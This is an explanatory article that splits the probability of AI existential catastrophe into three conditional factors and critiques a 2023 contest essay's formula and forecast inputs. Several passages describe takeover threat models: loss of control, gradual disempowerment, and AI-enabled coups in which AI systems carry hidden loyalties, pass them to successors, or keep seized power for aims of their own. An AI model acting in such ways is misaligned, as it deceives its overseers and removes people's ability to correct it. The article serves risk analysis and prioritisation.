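# Splitting the probability of existential catastrophe from AI into three factors: catastrophe, loss of control and recoverability

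## The question and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently and drastically short of what it could have become. People who work on the risk often state it as a single probability, nicknamed p(doom). In 2022 and 2023, two philanthropic organisations offered prize money for arguments that would change their own estimates. Both asked almost the same question: if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, arrives by 2070, how probable is an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over it? *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an essay that Mo Putera and co-authors entered in the second contest, splits the probability into three factors: the chance that an AI-related catastrophe happens,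 the chance that loss of control is its cause, and the chance that humanity cannot recover from it.

### Two contests, one question

The Future Fund, a grant-making programme that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the first contest. In September 2022 it published its working answer to the question, 15%, and offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved the figure down to 7% or up to 35%. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund said the prizes were this large because a change of mind would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in grants.

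The 15% was one of a set of figures that Nick Beckstead, then at the fund, described as his own and not necessarily the views of his team or its funders. He said he had not based them on a detailed statistical model. They were the odds at which he would be about equally willing to take either side of a bet. For the loss-of-control question he relied on an analysis by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had broken the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of premises and given each a probability. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's numbers were reasonable, though the final figure was perhaps somewhat low. Within weeks FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

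Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, took over the idea with a smaller prize pool of $225,000 for six winners. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched the contest in March with *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which posed two questions, one about when AGI would arrive and one about the risk if it did. The judges were an anonymous panel of the organisation's employees. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), their credences (degrees of belief, stated as probabilities) in an existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An entry could win by shifting credences, or by clarifying a concept or identifying the point on which a disagreement depended, which would show what research was worth doing next.

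### Conditional probability

Both contests asked for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Take a commuter who changes from a train to a bus. Over 100 journeys her train runs late 20 times, and on 10 of those 20 she misses the bus. On the 80 punctual journeys she still misses it 4 times, because she stops for coffee. The probability that she misses the bus given a late train, written P(miss | late), is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The probability that the train is late *and* she misses the bus is 10 out of 100, or 10%. This second figure is a joint probability, and the two are tied together by a simple rule:

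P(miss | late) = P(miss and late) / P(late) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50

Someone who says "50%" and someone who says "10%" may therefore agree completely about the trains.

The order of the two terms matters. P(late | miss) is the share of her missed buses that followed a late train, which is 10 out of 14, or about 71%. It is easy to confuse with P(miss | late), which is 50%. Discussions of AI risk need both kinds of figure, since they cover both how often a loss of control would end in catastrophe and what share of catastrophes would come from loss of control.

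Both contests took AGI by 2070 as given, so an answer to them doesn't imply any view on whether AGI will arrive by then. Beckstead gave separate probabilities for timing, 20% for AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at 10% could still answer 50% to the risk question. Their probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and a loss-of-control catastrophe follows would then be 5%.

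### AGI, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The condition depends on what "AGI" means, and the contests defined it differently. Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as having arrived once AI systems drove a transformation as profound as the one in that world, even if a few jobs stayed with humans. Open Philanthropy asked for AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Putera and his co-authors borrowed a stricter test from Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher: the AI can readily do every economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that putting the AI on the task would be profitable and would take less than a year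 of engineering and reorganising.

These differences change which futures the question is about. Beckstead's announcement automatically counted AI as AGI if it caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's potential. If a system with large gaps in its abilities wiped out humanity in 2050, his condition would hold and the disaster would be part of the answer. Under the Davidson test, the same system would not be AGI, so the condition would fail and the disaster would be excluded from the calculation.

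An AI-related catastrophe is a global disaster caused mainly by AI. The essay defines a "global disaster" as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, or some 800 million deaths with about eight billion people alive. Forecasting requires a threshold like this, and this one comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

An existential catastrophe is a different kind of thing, and the size of the death toll does not settle whether an event is one. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* supplied the standard definition, counted as existential any risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term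 potential. Both make permanence the mark. Putera and his co-authors, who cite Ord, turned the idea into three cases:

- extinction;
- a collapse that leaves no group of humans large enough to sustain a population;
- a dystopia, by which they mean a catastrophe that involves all of humanity and leaves it with less than a 50% chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years.

So the two terms only partly overlap. A pandemic that kills one person in eight is a catastrophe, but it isn't existential if the world rebuilds within a century. A worldwide dictatorship that takes power with little bloodshed and can never be removed may well be existential, though a measure based on deaths would not count it as a catastrophe.

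Loss of control means that humans cannot limit, redirect or stop what an AI system does, though people disagree about which cases count. If people use an AI to wage a war or spread a disease and it does what they want, the result is a catastrophe without loss of control.

### One number, several meanings

One participant in Open Philanthropy's contest asked the organisers about two points that the definitions left unclear. He first asked how bad an existential catastrophe had to be. He took the term to mean something like extinction in the near term, or at least a future much worse than technological stagnation, and wanted to know whether it also covered a future merely worse than it might have been. He also asked whether "an AGI system" meant one fairly self-contained thing with a clear set of controls, or whether humanity could also lose control of a whole ecosystem of AGIs. The organisers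 replied that it was debatable whether a civilisation that makes poor use of its "cosmic endowment", the resources of the reachable universe, has suffered an existential catastrophe, and that he could keep to recognisable cases such as extinction, collapse or dystopia. They also accepted losing control of an ecosystem as a topic.

That was a sensible reply from people who wanted a wide range of essays, but it meant that two entrants could both answer 20% and be talking about different events. One might mean that a single system escapes its operators and kills everyone within a few years. The other might mean that humanity lives on in comfort while thousands of AI systems, none of them obviously rebellious, steer it into a far poorer future than it could have had. The first entrant might give the second scenario a probability of 60%, while the second entrant might give the first scenario 2%.

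The same person can hold several such estimates at once, so a quoted "p(doom)" is ambiguous unless the outcome is named. In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put about 20% on human extinction as a result of building it and about 20% on an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two.

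The time limits also differ. Both contests set a deadline for AGI to arrive but none for the catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070, while Putera and his co-authors counted anything in the next 1,000 years. It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy's own panellists meant their 5% to 50% range to include wars and engineered plagues, because the contest question contains the words "due to loss of control" but the sentence that reports the range does not.

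### What a single number hides

Suppose now that everyone does agree on the terms. A single probability still conceals why a person holds it. Here are three invented people with invented figures, each of whom multiplies three judgements to reach an answer:

| | A catastrophe happens, given AGI | Loss of control causes it | Humanity never recovers | Answer to the contest question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
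| Ada | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Ben | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9% |
| Chloe | 10% | 90% | 100% | 9% |

These three people would give similar answers in a survey, but for different reasons. Ada thinks a catastrophe is very likely and attributes most of that risk to people. Chloe thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but expects that nearly any catastrophe would come from a system nobody could stop and that humanity would not survive it. Evidence that societies rebuild well after great losses should lower Ada's estimate, but Chloe could disregard it because she expects no survivors.

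The contest question also leaves out part of what they believe. Ada assigns a 72% probability (80% of her 90%) to a catastrophe that doesn't involve loss of control, and her 9% excludes all of it. If she thinks half of those disasters would be permanent too, her total for existential catastrophe is 45%, five times the figure she submitted. By the same reasoning, Ben's total is 15% and Chloe's is 10%. A funder who read only the three entries couldn't tell that Ada was by far the most worried.

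Disagreement between totals is as hard to interpret as agreement. The ends of Open Philanthropy's range differ by a factor of ten. Two panellists could be that far apart because one thinks catastrophe ten times as probable as the other does, while they agree on its causes and on the prospects of recovery. They could also be that far apart because they differ by a little more than a factor of two on each of the three judgements, since 2.15 × 2.15 × 2.15 is about 10. A funder who sees only the totals cannot tell whether there is one large dispute to work on or three modest ones.

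### The 2023 essay

Putera and his co-authors worried about the part of the risk that the contest question leaves out. They read Open Philanthropy's published work as mainly concerned with misaligned power-seeking AI, meaning capable systems that have objectives their makers did not intend and reasons to take power away from humans to pursue them. They suspected that catastrophes in which humans stay in control might be about as dangerous to humanity's long-term future. They wanted the organisation to put more effort into two of these, full-scale nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more probable or more severe.

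To serve this purpose, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* starts from all the futures in which AGI exists by 2070 and sorts every AGI-related catastrophe into a class, whereas Carlsmith had worked through the successive conditions for one kind of disaster. The classes have to add up, so anyone who raises the share for loss of control must lower the share for everything else. This helps constrain guesses that nobody can check against past cases. The sorting also yields a figure for the catastrophes that the contest had not asked about.

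The essay's answer to the contest question was about 6%. It describes its model as resting on many assumptions and best guesses, says there was not enough time to test its main claims thoroughly, and advises others to do so. When a commenter challenged parts of the analysis, a co-author conceded that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers and relied less on reading the literature. The contest received 135 submissions, and the essay was not among the six winners (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

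However, its three factors match the three judgements on which Ada, Ben and Chloe differ. The first is the probability of any AI-related catastrophe, given that AGI arrives by 2070. The second is the proportion of those catastrophes that are caused by loss of control. The third is the probability that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe caused by loss of control.

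## How the three factors are derived, and what they leave out

The product of three factors follows from the rule that tied the late trains to the missed buses, rearranged as a recipe for a joint probability:

P(late and miss) = P(late) × P(miss | late) = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

Let C stand for an AI-related catastrophe, L for loss of control being its cause, and U for humanity never recovering from it. A comma between letters means "and", and every probability here supposes that AGI arrives by 2070. For C and L, the recipe reads:

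P(C, L | AGI) = P(C | AGI) × P(L | C, AGI)

To bring in U, treat "C and L" as one event and use the recipe again:

P(C, L, U | AGI) = P(C, L | AGI) × P(U | L, C, AGI)

Replacing P(C, L | AGI) with its own two factors gives the full product:

P(C, L, U | AGI) = P(C | AGI) × P(L | C, AGI) × P(U | L, C, AGI)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. Two events are independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The chain rule allows for dependence because each factor is conditional on the events before it. If losing control makes recovery harder, for example, the third factor is higher and the product is still correct. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities, P(C) × P(L) × P(U), would require independence.

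The probability can be factored in any order. Someone could begin with P(L | AGI), the chance that humans lose control of an AI system at all, and then ask how often that loss leads to catastrophe. The answer would be the same, but it would rest on different evidence. Putera and his co-authors begin with the catastrophe and then ask what caused it. This lets them use public forecasts of global catastrophe for the first factor, and they don't have to estimate how often humans will lose control of AI without disastrous results.

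### A joint probability with a conditional label

The formula in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* has the product of these three factors on the right, but its left side is "p(existential catastrophe | LoC)", where LoC means loss of control. In standard notation, the left side is a conditional probability, the chance of an existential catastrophe given that humans have lost control. The product on the right is the joint probability that the whole sequence happens, given only that AGI arrives.

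The joint probability of loss of control and existential catastrophe can differ greatly from the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures with AGI, humans lose control of an AI system in 20, the loss causes a catastrophe in 10 of those 20, and humanity never recovers in 8 of those 10. The joint probability is 8 out of 100, or 8%, and the conditional probability is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

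The essay mislabels its 6% figure. Taken literally, the label implies that humanity would come through about 94 of every 100 losses of control, which Putera and his co-authors don't believe. Their final figures imply that about 63% of the catastrophes caused by loss of control would be permanent. They also give the same label to an intermediate figure of 22%, which is the share of AI-related catastrophes that are both unrecoverable and due to loss of control. The mistake doesn't affect their arithmetic, and their opening summary describes the 6% correctly in words. It matters when someone takes the formula from the essay and compares it with another person's estimate of what would follow a loss of control.

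### Four kinds of catastrophe

AI-related catastrophes can be sorted into a table with four cells, according to whether they result from loss of control and whether humanity recovers. The product of the three factors is the probability of the cell in which loss of control causes a catastrophe and humanity does not recover. Before making any estimates, Putera and his co-authors filled in the table twice with invented figures to show what depends on the real values. Each figure is a percentage of futures in which AGI exists by 2070.

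| | Example 1: loss of control | Example 1: no loss of control | Example 2: loss of control | Example 2: no loss of control | Total in either example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 8% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Recoverable | 2% | 14% | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| All AI-related catastrophes | 10% | 16% | 10% | 16% | 26% |

In Example 1, loss of control makes up 8 of the 10 percentage points of unrecoverable risk, or 80%. A funder who cared about permanent losses would have good reason to concentrate on it. In Example 2, loss of control makes up half of the unrecoverable risk. The essay's case for broader priorities depends on the claim that Example 2 is closer to the truth.

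The two examples have the same first factor, 26%, and the same second factor, 10/26 or about 38%. They differ only in the chances of recovery. The third factor is 80% in Example 1 and 50% in Example 2, so the product of the three factors falls from 8% to 5%. For catastrophes without loss of control, the chance of never recovering is 2/16, about 13%, in Example 1 and 5/16, about 31%, in Example 2.

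The 80% figure here has two meanings, which match only because of the numbers chosen. It is the share of unrecoverable catastrophes that come from loss of control, and also the share of loss-of-control catastrophes that are unrecoverable, which is the third factor. Both are 8 out of 10 because the top row and the loss-of-control column each add up to 10%. If the unrecoverable risk from misuse and war were 8% instead of 2%, loss of control would account for only half of the total unrecoverable risk, but the third factor would still be 80%.

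Example 1 also shows the effect of wrongly assuming that recoverability is independent of loss of control. In it, 10 out of 26 catastrophes, or about 38%, are unrecoverable. Someone who used that overall rate as the third factor, instead of the rate for catastrophes involving loss of control, would get 26% × 38% × 38%, or a little under 4%, when the correct answer is 8%.

### The missing term

The table covers 26 of every 100 futures. In the other 74, no AI-related catastrophe happens, and the product includes no existential loss from those futures.

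A fuller formula appears in a recent analysis of how AI might bring about the worst outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, let E stand for any of three endings: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that can never be reversed, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Every future that reaches one of these endings either contains a catastrophe or does not, so:

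P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The first part is the chain rule again, and the sum doesn't assume independence either. It would also hold with "given AGI" added to every term. The last term covers permanent loss without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who drops this term is assuming its probability is zero.

That is a strong assumption, as a further use of the chain rule shows:

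P(E and not C) = P(not C) × P(E | not C)

Unless catastrophe is certain, the term is zero only if no future without a catastrophe ends in permanent loss. The table gives catastrophe a probability of 26%, so P(not C) is 74%. If one in twenty of the futures without a catastrophe ended in permanent loss, the term would add 3.7 percentage points to the 10 points of unrecoverable risk in the table. If one in ten did, it would add 7.4. These rates are invented, but they show that even a modest chance of such a loss adds a good deal to the total risk when most futures have no catastrophe.

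The contest question covered only loss of control, so a complete answer to it needs only part of the missing term:

P(C, L, U | AGI) + P(E, L, not C | AGI)

In the second expression, L means that loss of control causes the permanent loss without a catastrophe in between. The essay's 6% is an estimate of only the first expression.

### Slow disasters are not always in the missing term

The division between the product and the missing term is not a division between sudden and slow disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024) helps to show why in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. She calls a risk decisive if it would come from an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. She calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions would build up and weaken society until some triggering event caused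 an irreversible collapse.

Her example of the accumulative kind takes place in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals can break into household devices, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate abroad, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

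The decline takes years, but it ends in a disaster that could easily kill a tenth of humanity, in which case the product would include it. An abrupt seizure of power might be over in a week with few deaths, and the product would leave it out. The missing term covers outcomes that don't pass through a catastrophe, which the essay's forecasts define as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. That threshold can give odd results, since a collapse that killed half of humanity at an even pace over a century would never reach it.

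Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as saying that by a catastrophe he means a single decisive event, rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. The three-factor product fits that definition because its first factor is the probability of an event. It has no obvious place for a loss that can't be tied to a particular time.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of such a loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may stop cooperating if things get bad enough. This second protection is easy to overlook because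 every society so far has had it.

AI could gradually remove human control. Suppose that AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that use AI instead, so human labour earns a shrinking share of income, and AI systems make more of the decisions about what to produce and where to invest. Governments then get less of their revenue from people's work and rely less on people to administer and enforce the law, so they have less reason to respond to citizens. AI systems also produce more of what people read, watch and talk to, and increasingly influence what people want and believe.

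Changes in one area speed up changes in the others. Wealth buys political influence and shapes opinion, while politics and opinion determine how far firms may go in replacing people. No AI system needs to rebel at any stage. If the process goes far enough, people lose the power to affect the outcomes that matter to them and cannot regain it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks even though they may be growing richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The relative form belongs entirely in the missing term, but the absolute form may not, since people who cannot get food die. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies the process as a gradual loss of control, describes a similar path in which widespread use of AI displaces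 people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. If that happened quickly across much of the world, the product would include it as a catastrophe.

The main objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique of both Kasirzadeh's scenario and this one, argues that both contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, as though nobody would organise, strike, legislate or refuse to use the technology. People have often changed the course of a technology after its invention. Jedlička borrows the war historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

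Kulveit and colleagues think that noticing the problem may not be enough for people to coordinate, because a firm or country that holds back on its own falls behind those that carry on. They also doubt that one part of society would reliably keep another in check. For example, an economy run by AI would have the money to influence the government that voters might hope will restrain it.

This reply is more convincing about the late stages than the early ones. A general strike has little force once employers can do without the strikers, but today they can't, and the warning signs would appear while people still had leverage. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to lower the probability of gradual disempowerment, but not to zero. Jedlička argues for a wider range of possible futures, in which trends may branch, reverse or break off suddenly, and some of these futures involve major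 social conflict. If resistance made the conflict violent enough to count as a catastrophe, that future would be counted in the product of the three factors instead of the missing term.

### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also seize power using AI systems that do exactly what it asks. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider this danger from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

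*AI-enabled coups* starts its argument from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, which limits power almost everywhere. An army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, so a would-be ruler must persuade many people to go along, and some may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him and will not refuse an unlawful order. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems which seem to obey the law would help him seize power. If those systems helped to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and other institutions might then install the new versions without knowing about it. Finally, senior people in a company or government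 could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use their skill in planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to build up enough power for a coup.

None of this requires mass death. A coup that started a civil war or a nuclear exchange could fall under C, but a coup that met no effective resistance would not.

A successful coup is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. There have been many coups, and none has destroyed humanity's prospects. Dictators die, their allies desert them, their economies fail and their neighbours invade. Someone who argues that an AI-enabled coup would be different has to explain what would stop these things from bringing the regime down.

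A ruler with a workforce of loyal AI systems would not depend on people who could desert him, and the systems could continue to enforce his wishes after his death. But even a perfectly secure dictatorship in one country leaves the rest of the world free. For the outcome to be existential, the country's lead in AI must also let it dominate the others, or the same thing must happen in all of them. Two of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend would make such dominance harder. AI projects would share their most advanced systems with several parties, and governments would buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Davidson and colleagues also call for enforceable rules against misuse and for audits that look for secret loyalties.

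A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that someone who uses AI to seize a country must trust it with the means of doing so, and would have few people left who could keep the AI in check. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power, so a plot that began with humans in full control could end as a loss of control. The coup would still be in the missing term if few people died, but it would move from the part that the contest question excludes to the part that it includes.

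### Lock-in of poor values

Lock-in means that some feature of society, such as its values or form of government, becomes permanent. A coup could cause it, but so could a treaty or a popular vote.

Societies have changed in the past because each generation partly rejected the views of the one before, officials bent rules they found cruel, and countries with better institutions outdid their rivals. Soon after AGI arrives, those in power might settle large questions, such as who may own the new wealth, what people may say and whether digital minds have rights, and train AI systems to uphold their decisions. Those systems would not age or lose conviction, and exact copies could replace any that failed. If they also oversaw education, enforcement and the design of later AI, they would resist each of the old sources of change. A mistake that earlier societies might have corrected in a century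 could then last as long as civilisation does.

Both halves of this story are open to doubt. No human institution has lasted anything like that long, and plans to fix the future have a poor record. It is also unclear who decides that the values are poor, since people disagree about which futures are bad. It is odd to group a peaceful, prosperous world with extinction because it falls short of some philosopher's ideal. Zvi, in *Stages of Survival*, sorts possible futures into five outcomes, none defined by a death toll, and finds the same problem throughout. People who agree about what would happen, such as AI systems running everything and treating people well, may still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. He thinks such disagreements account for more of the dispute over the probability of doom than people realise.

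A partial answer is to judge a society by its ability to correct itself. Sienicki and Sienicki describe meaningful human agency as the practical ability to shape the aims that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. By that test, a society with mediocre values has lost nothing permanently if it can still revise them. Without that ability, even a society with admirable values is in danger, because it cannot correct its mistakes. The test doesn't remove all disagreement about values, but it narrows the question to one that people with different ideals can discuss.

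Permanence is the weakest part of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone claiming permanence must explain why every realistic means of recovery would stay unavailable. For lock-in, that means showing that AI could preserve a social order for thousands of years despite accidents, rivals and its own errors. Nobody has seen this happen, so any probability assigned to it is a judgement about technology that doesn't exist.

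### How the essay misses outcomes that it lists

Putera and his co-authors knew about these possibilities. The appendix to their essay sorts dangers by whether they count as loss of control. Those that do not include stable totalitarianism, in which AI lets a small group gain and keep unprecedented power; "lame" futures, in which humanity locks in values or institutions that fall short of its potential; and the erosion of human values under competitive pressure. Their definition of existential catastrophe also includes dystopia.

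The first factor comes from a forecast that counts deaths, so a bloodless dictatorship contributes nothing to the 26%, and every later step of the calculation divides up that 26%. The scenario tree used for the second and third factors also starts by assuming that a catastrophe has happened. The authors describe their classification as collectively exhaustive, which is a reasonable aim for catastrophes, but it still leaves out existential outcomes that don't involve one.

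The omission affects both sides of the comparison. The essay's examples of loss of control include Paul Christiano's story "You get what you measure", in which society pursues whatever it can easily measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, while human judgement slowly loses its influence. Such a future could be an existential catastrophe without a sudden fall in population. The essay's answer to the contest question therefore leaves out some of the scenarios it gives as examples.

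This also weakens a defence that Putera and his co-authors offer for the first factor. They admit that they took it from existing forecasts because they had no time to model it, but argue that an error there would not change their main recommendation, since it would raise or lower every estimate in the same proportion. That is true if 26% is too high or too low as an estimate of lethal catastrophes. But the missing term has to be added to the estimates, and it need not be split equally between loss of control and everything else. Suppose that unrecoverable risk is 5% with loss of control and 5% without it, as in Example 2, and that bloodless coups and lock-in add another 5 percentage points to the risk without loss of control. That risk is then 10%, twice the risk with loss of control. This strengthens the case for looking beyond loss of control, but nuclear war and engineered pandemics,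 the two dangers that the essay puts forward, are then only part of the risk without loss of control.

### Two ways to repair the formula

One fix is to widen the definition of catastrophe to include permanent losses without mass death. The other is to keep the definition and add a separate term. The table below applies both fixes to Example 2, using invented figures: 6% of futures with AGI end in permanent loss without a catastrophe, half of them through loss of control. The last row gives the answer to the contest question.

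| | Example 2 as it stands | With a wider definition | With a separate term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Second factor | 38% | 41% | 38% |
| Third factor | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Product | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| Permanent loss without a catastrophe, from loss of control | left out | in the product | 3% |
| Answer | 5% | 8% | 8% |

Both repairs give 8%, as they must if the assumptions are the same. Widening the definition keeps the formula short, but forecasts that count deaths can no longer supply the first factor, and no agreed measure exists to replace them. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and they say the scale is not calibrated and has no universal threshold.

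The wider definition also makes the third factor harder to interpret. That factor rises from 50% to 62% in the table because the new cases are permanent by definition and so count as unrecoverable, even though no one's view of how well societies rebuild after a disaster has changed. The number is therefore no longer much use for judging whether stockpiling food or preserving knowledge would help. Also counting temporary disempowerment would avoid this circularity, but the definition would then need a rule for how much influence people must lose, and for how long, before the loss counts as a catastrophe.

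Adding a separate term leaves the three factors and the forecasts behind them unchanged, but it requires another estimate, which is even harder to make because there are no past cases to count. The product and the new term must also cover the same period. If a dictatorship takes power peacefully and then starves a tenth of its subjects thirty years later, whether the case belongs to the product or the new term depends on how far ahead the estimate extends. The total is also no longer proportional to the first factor. Halving the chance of catastrophe in the example would cut the product from 5% to 2.5%, but it would not reduce the other 3%, and might even raise it slightly, because more futures would avoid catastrophe and could then fail in a quieter way.

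The separate term is the better repair. It leaves the third factor as a question about recovery, and it shows openly how much of the answer rests on the weakest evidence. The chain rule can break up the new term too. If D stands for a worldwide loss of human influence, whether to AI systems or to a small group, and "permanent" means that people never regain it, then:

P(D, permanent, not C) = P(not C) × P(D | not C) × P(permanent | D, not C)

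Multiplying invented values of 74%, 40% and 20% gives about 6%, the amount assumed in the example. Lock-in by popular consent fits D only once people can no longer reverse their choice. Someone persuaded by Jedlička that people would resist should lower the 40%, and someone who doubts that any regime could last thousands of years should lower the 20%.

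## The first factor: the probability of any AI-related catastrophe given AGI

Putera and his co-authors assembled their 26% from numbers that other people had published. Two were forecasts from Metaculus. In October 2018 Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked the site's users how probable such a fall was within any period of five years. A companion question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* supposes that a global catastrophe has happened and asks whether an AI failure caused it. In May 2023 the answers were 38% and 46%, and the chain rule combines them:

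P(AI-related catastrophe by 2100) = 0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 0.17

Neither question mentions AGI. To bring it in, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides by the probability that AGI arrives by 2070. The essay takes that probability, "more than 65%", from a model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy:

0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 0.26

Without the rounding to 17%, the answer would be nearly 27%. A third Metaculus question, on whether an AI catastrophe would kill almost everyone, matters only for the chances of recovery.

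### Testing the division

As with the late trains, P(C | AGI) is the joint probability P(C, AGI) divided by P(AGI), where "AGI" means that AGI arrives by 2070. The essay divides P(C) instead, and P(C) also counts the catastrophes in all the other futures:

P(C) = P(C, AGI) + P(C, no AGI by 2070)

The division is therefore exact only if the last term is zero, which it probably isn't. An AI system well short of AGI might cause a catastrophe in 2045 that keeps the survivors from building AGI. Or AGI might arrive in 2080 and a catastrophe might follow in 2090. The Metaculus forecast covers both cases because it runs to 2100, thirty years past the deadline for AGI.

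To see the size of the error, suppose that out of 100 futures, 65 have AGI by 2070 and 17 have an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. If one in ten of the 35 futures without AGI has such a catastrophe, they account for 3.5 of the 17, leaving 13.5 among the 65 futures with AGI. The first factor is then 13.5 out of 65, or 21%.

So 26% is an upper bound. If AGI doesn't make an AI-related catastrophe less likely, and few people would claim it does, then P(C | AGI) is at least P(C), or 17%. The essay's inputs support any value from 17% to 26%, and the essay reports the top of that range. The figure would also be lower if the essay divided by a number above 65%, since its input is "more than 65%".

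Two other mismatches are reasons to raise it. First, the contest set no deadline for the catastrophe, but if AGI arrived in 2069, the forecast would cover only the next 31 years. Second, the Metaculus question counts a catastrophe as AI's if it results principally from the deployment of AI systems, and the same series has separate questions for nuclear war and biotechnology. If an AI system helps someone design a plague, a forecaster could reasonably attribute the deaths to biotechnology. Putera and his co-authors count such plagues as AI-related, so their 17% may leave out some of the risk they have in mind.

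### The same calculation with newer forecasts

Both Metaculus questions are still open. In August 2025, the forecast on Tamay's population question was 35%, and Metaculus users gave AI a 28% share of the blame. The population forecast was still 35% in late 2025, from 413 people, and AI's share had fallen to 25% by June 2026, from 468 people. The bottom row of the table uses these later figures. The last two columns divide the product of the two figures by two different probabilities of AGI by 2070.

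| | Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | AI's share | AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | Divided by 65% | Divided by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 38% | 46% | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| June 2026 | 35% (late 2025) | 25% | 9% | 13% | 10% |

On the essay's own method, then, the first factor has halved in three years, from 26% to 13%.

AI's share also falls when the other risks grow, so its decline doesn't prove that forecasters think AI is safer. Metaculus showed 30% on the population question when 347 people had answered it, and AI's share was 35% when 368 people had answered Tamay's question about the cause. Together these imply a 10.5% risk from AI and a 19.5% risk from everything else. The August 2025 figures imply 9.8% from AI and 25.2% from everything else. AI's share had dropped by a fifth, but the implied risk from AI had hardly changed.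 If the population forecast stayed at 35% after late 2025, then from May 2023 to June 2026 the implied risk from AI halved and the implied risk from other causes rose from about 20% to about 26%.

The 65% also looks low beside the site's other forecasts. In June 2026 Metaculus users gave February 2033 as their median date for the first general AI system, with a range that ended in June 2041. Their criteria differ from the essay's, but people who expect general AI on those dates must put the probability of AGI by 2070 far above 65%. If that probability is 90%, the first factor is about 10%. A greater chance of AGI lowers this factor because the calculation keeps the number of catastrophes fixed, so the same 9 catastrophes are spread over 90 futures with AGI instead of 65. Someone who became more confident of AGI would presumably raise the 9 as well.

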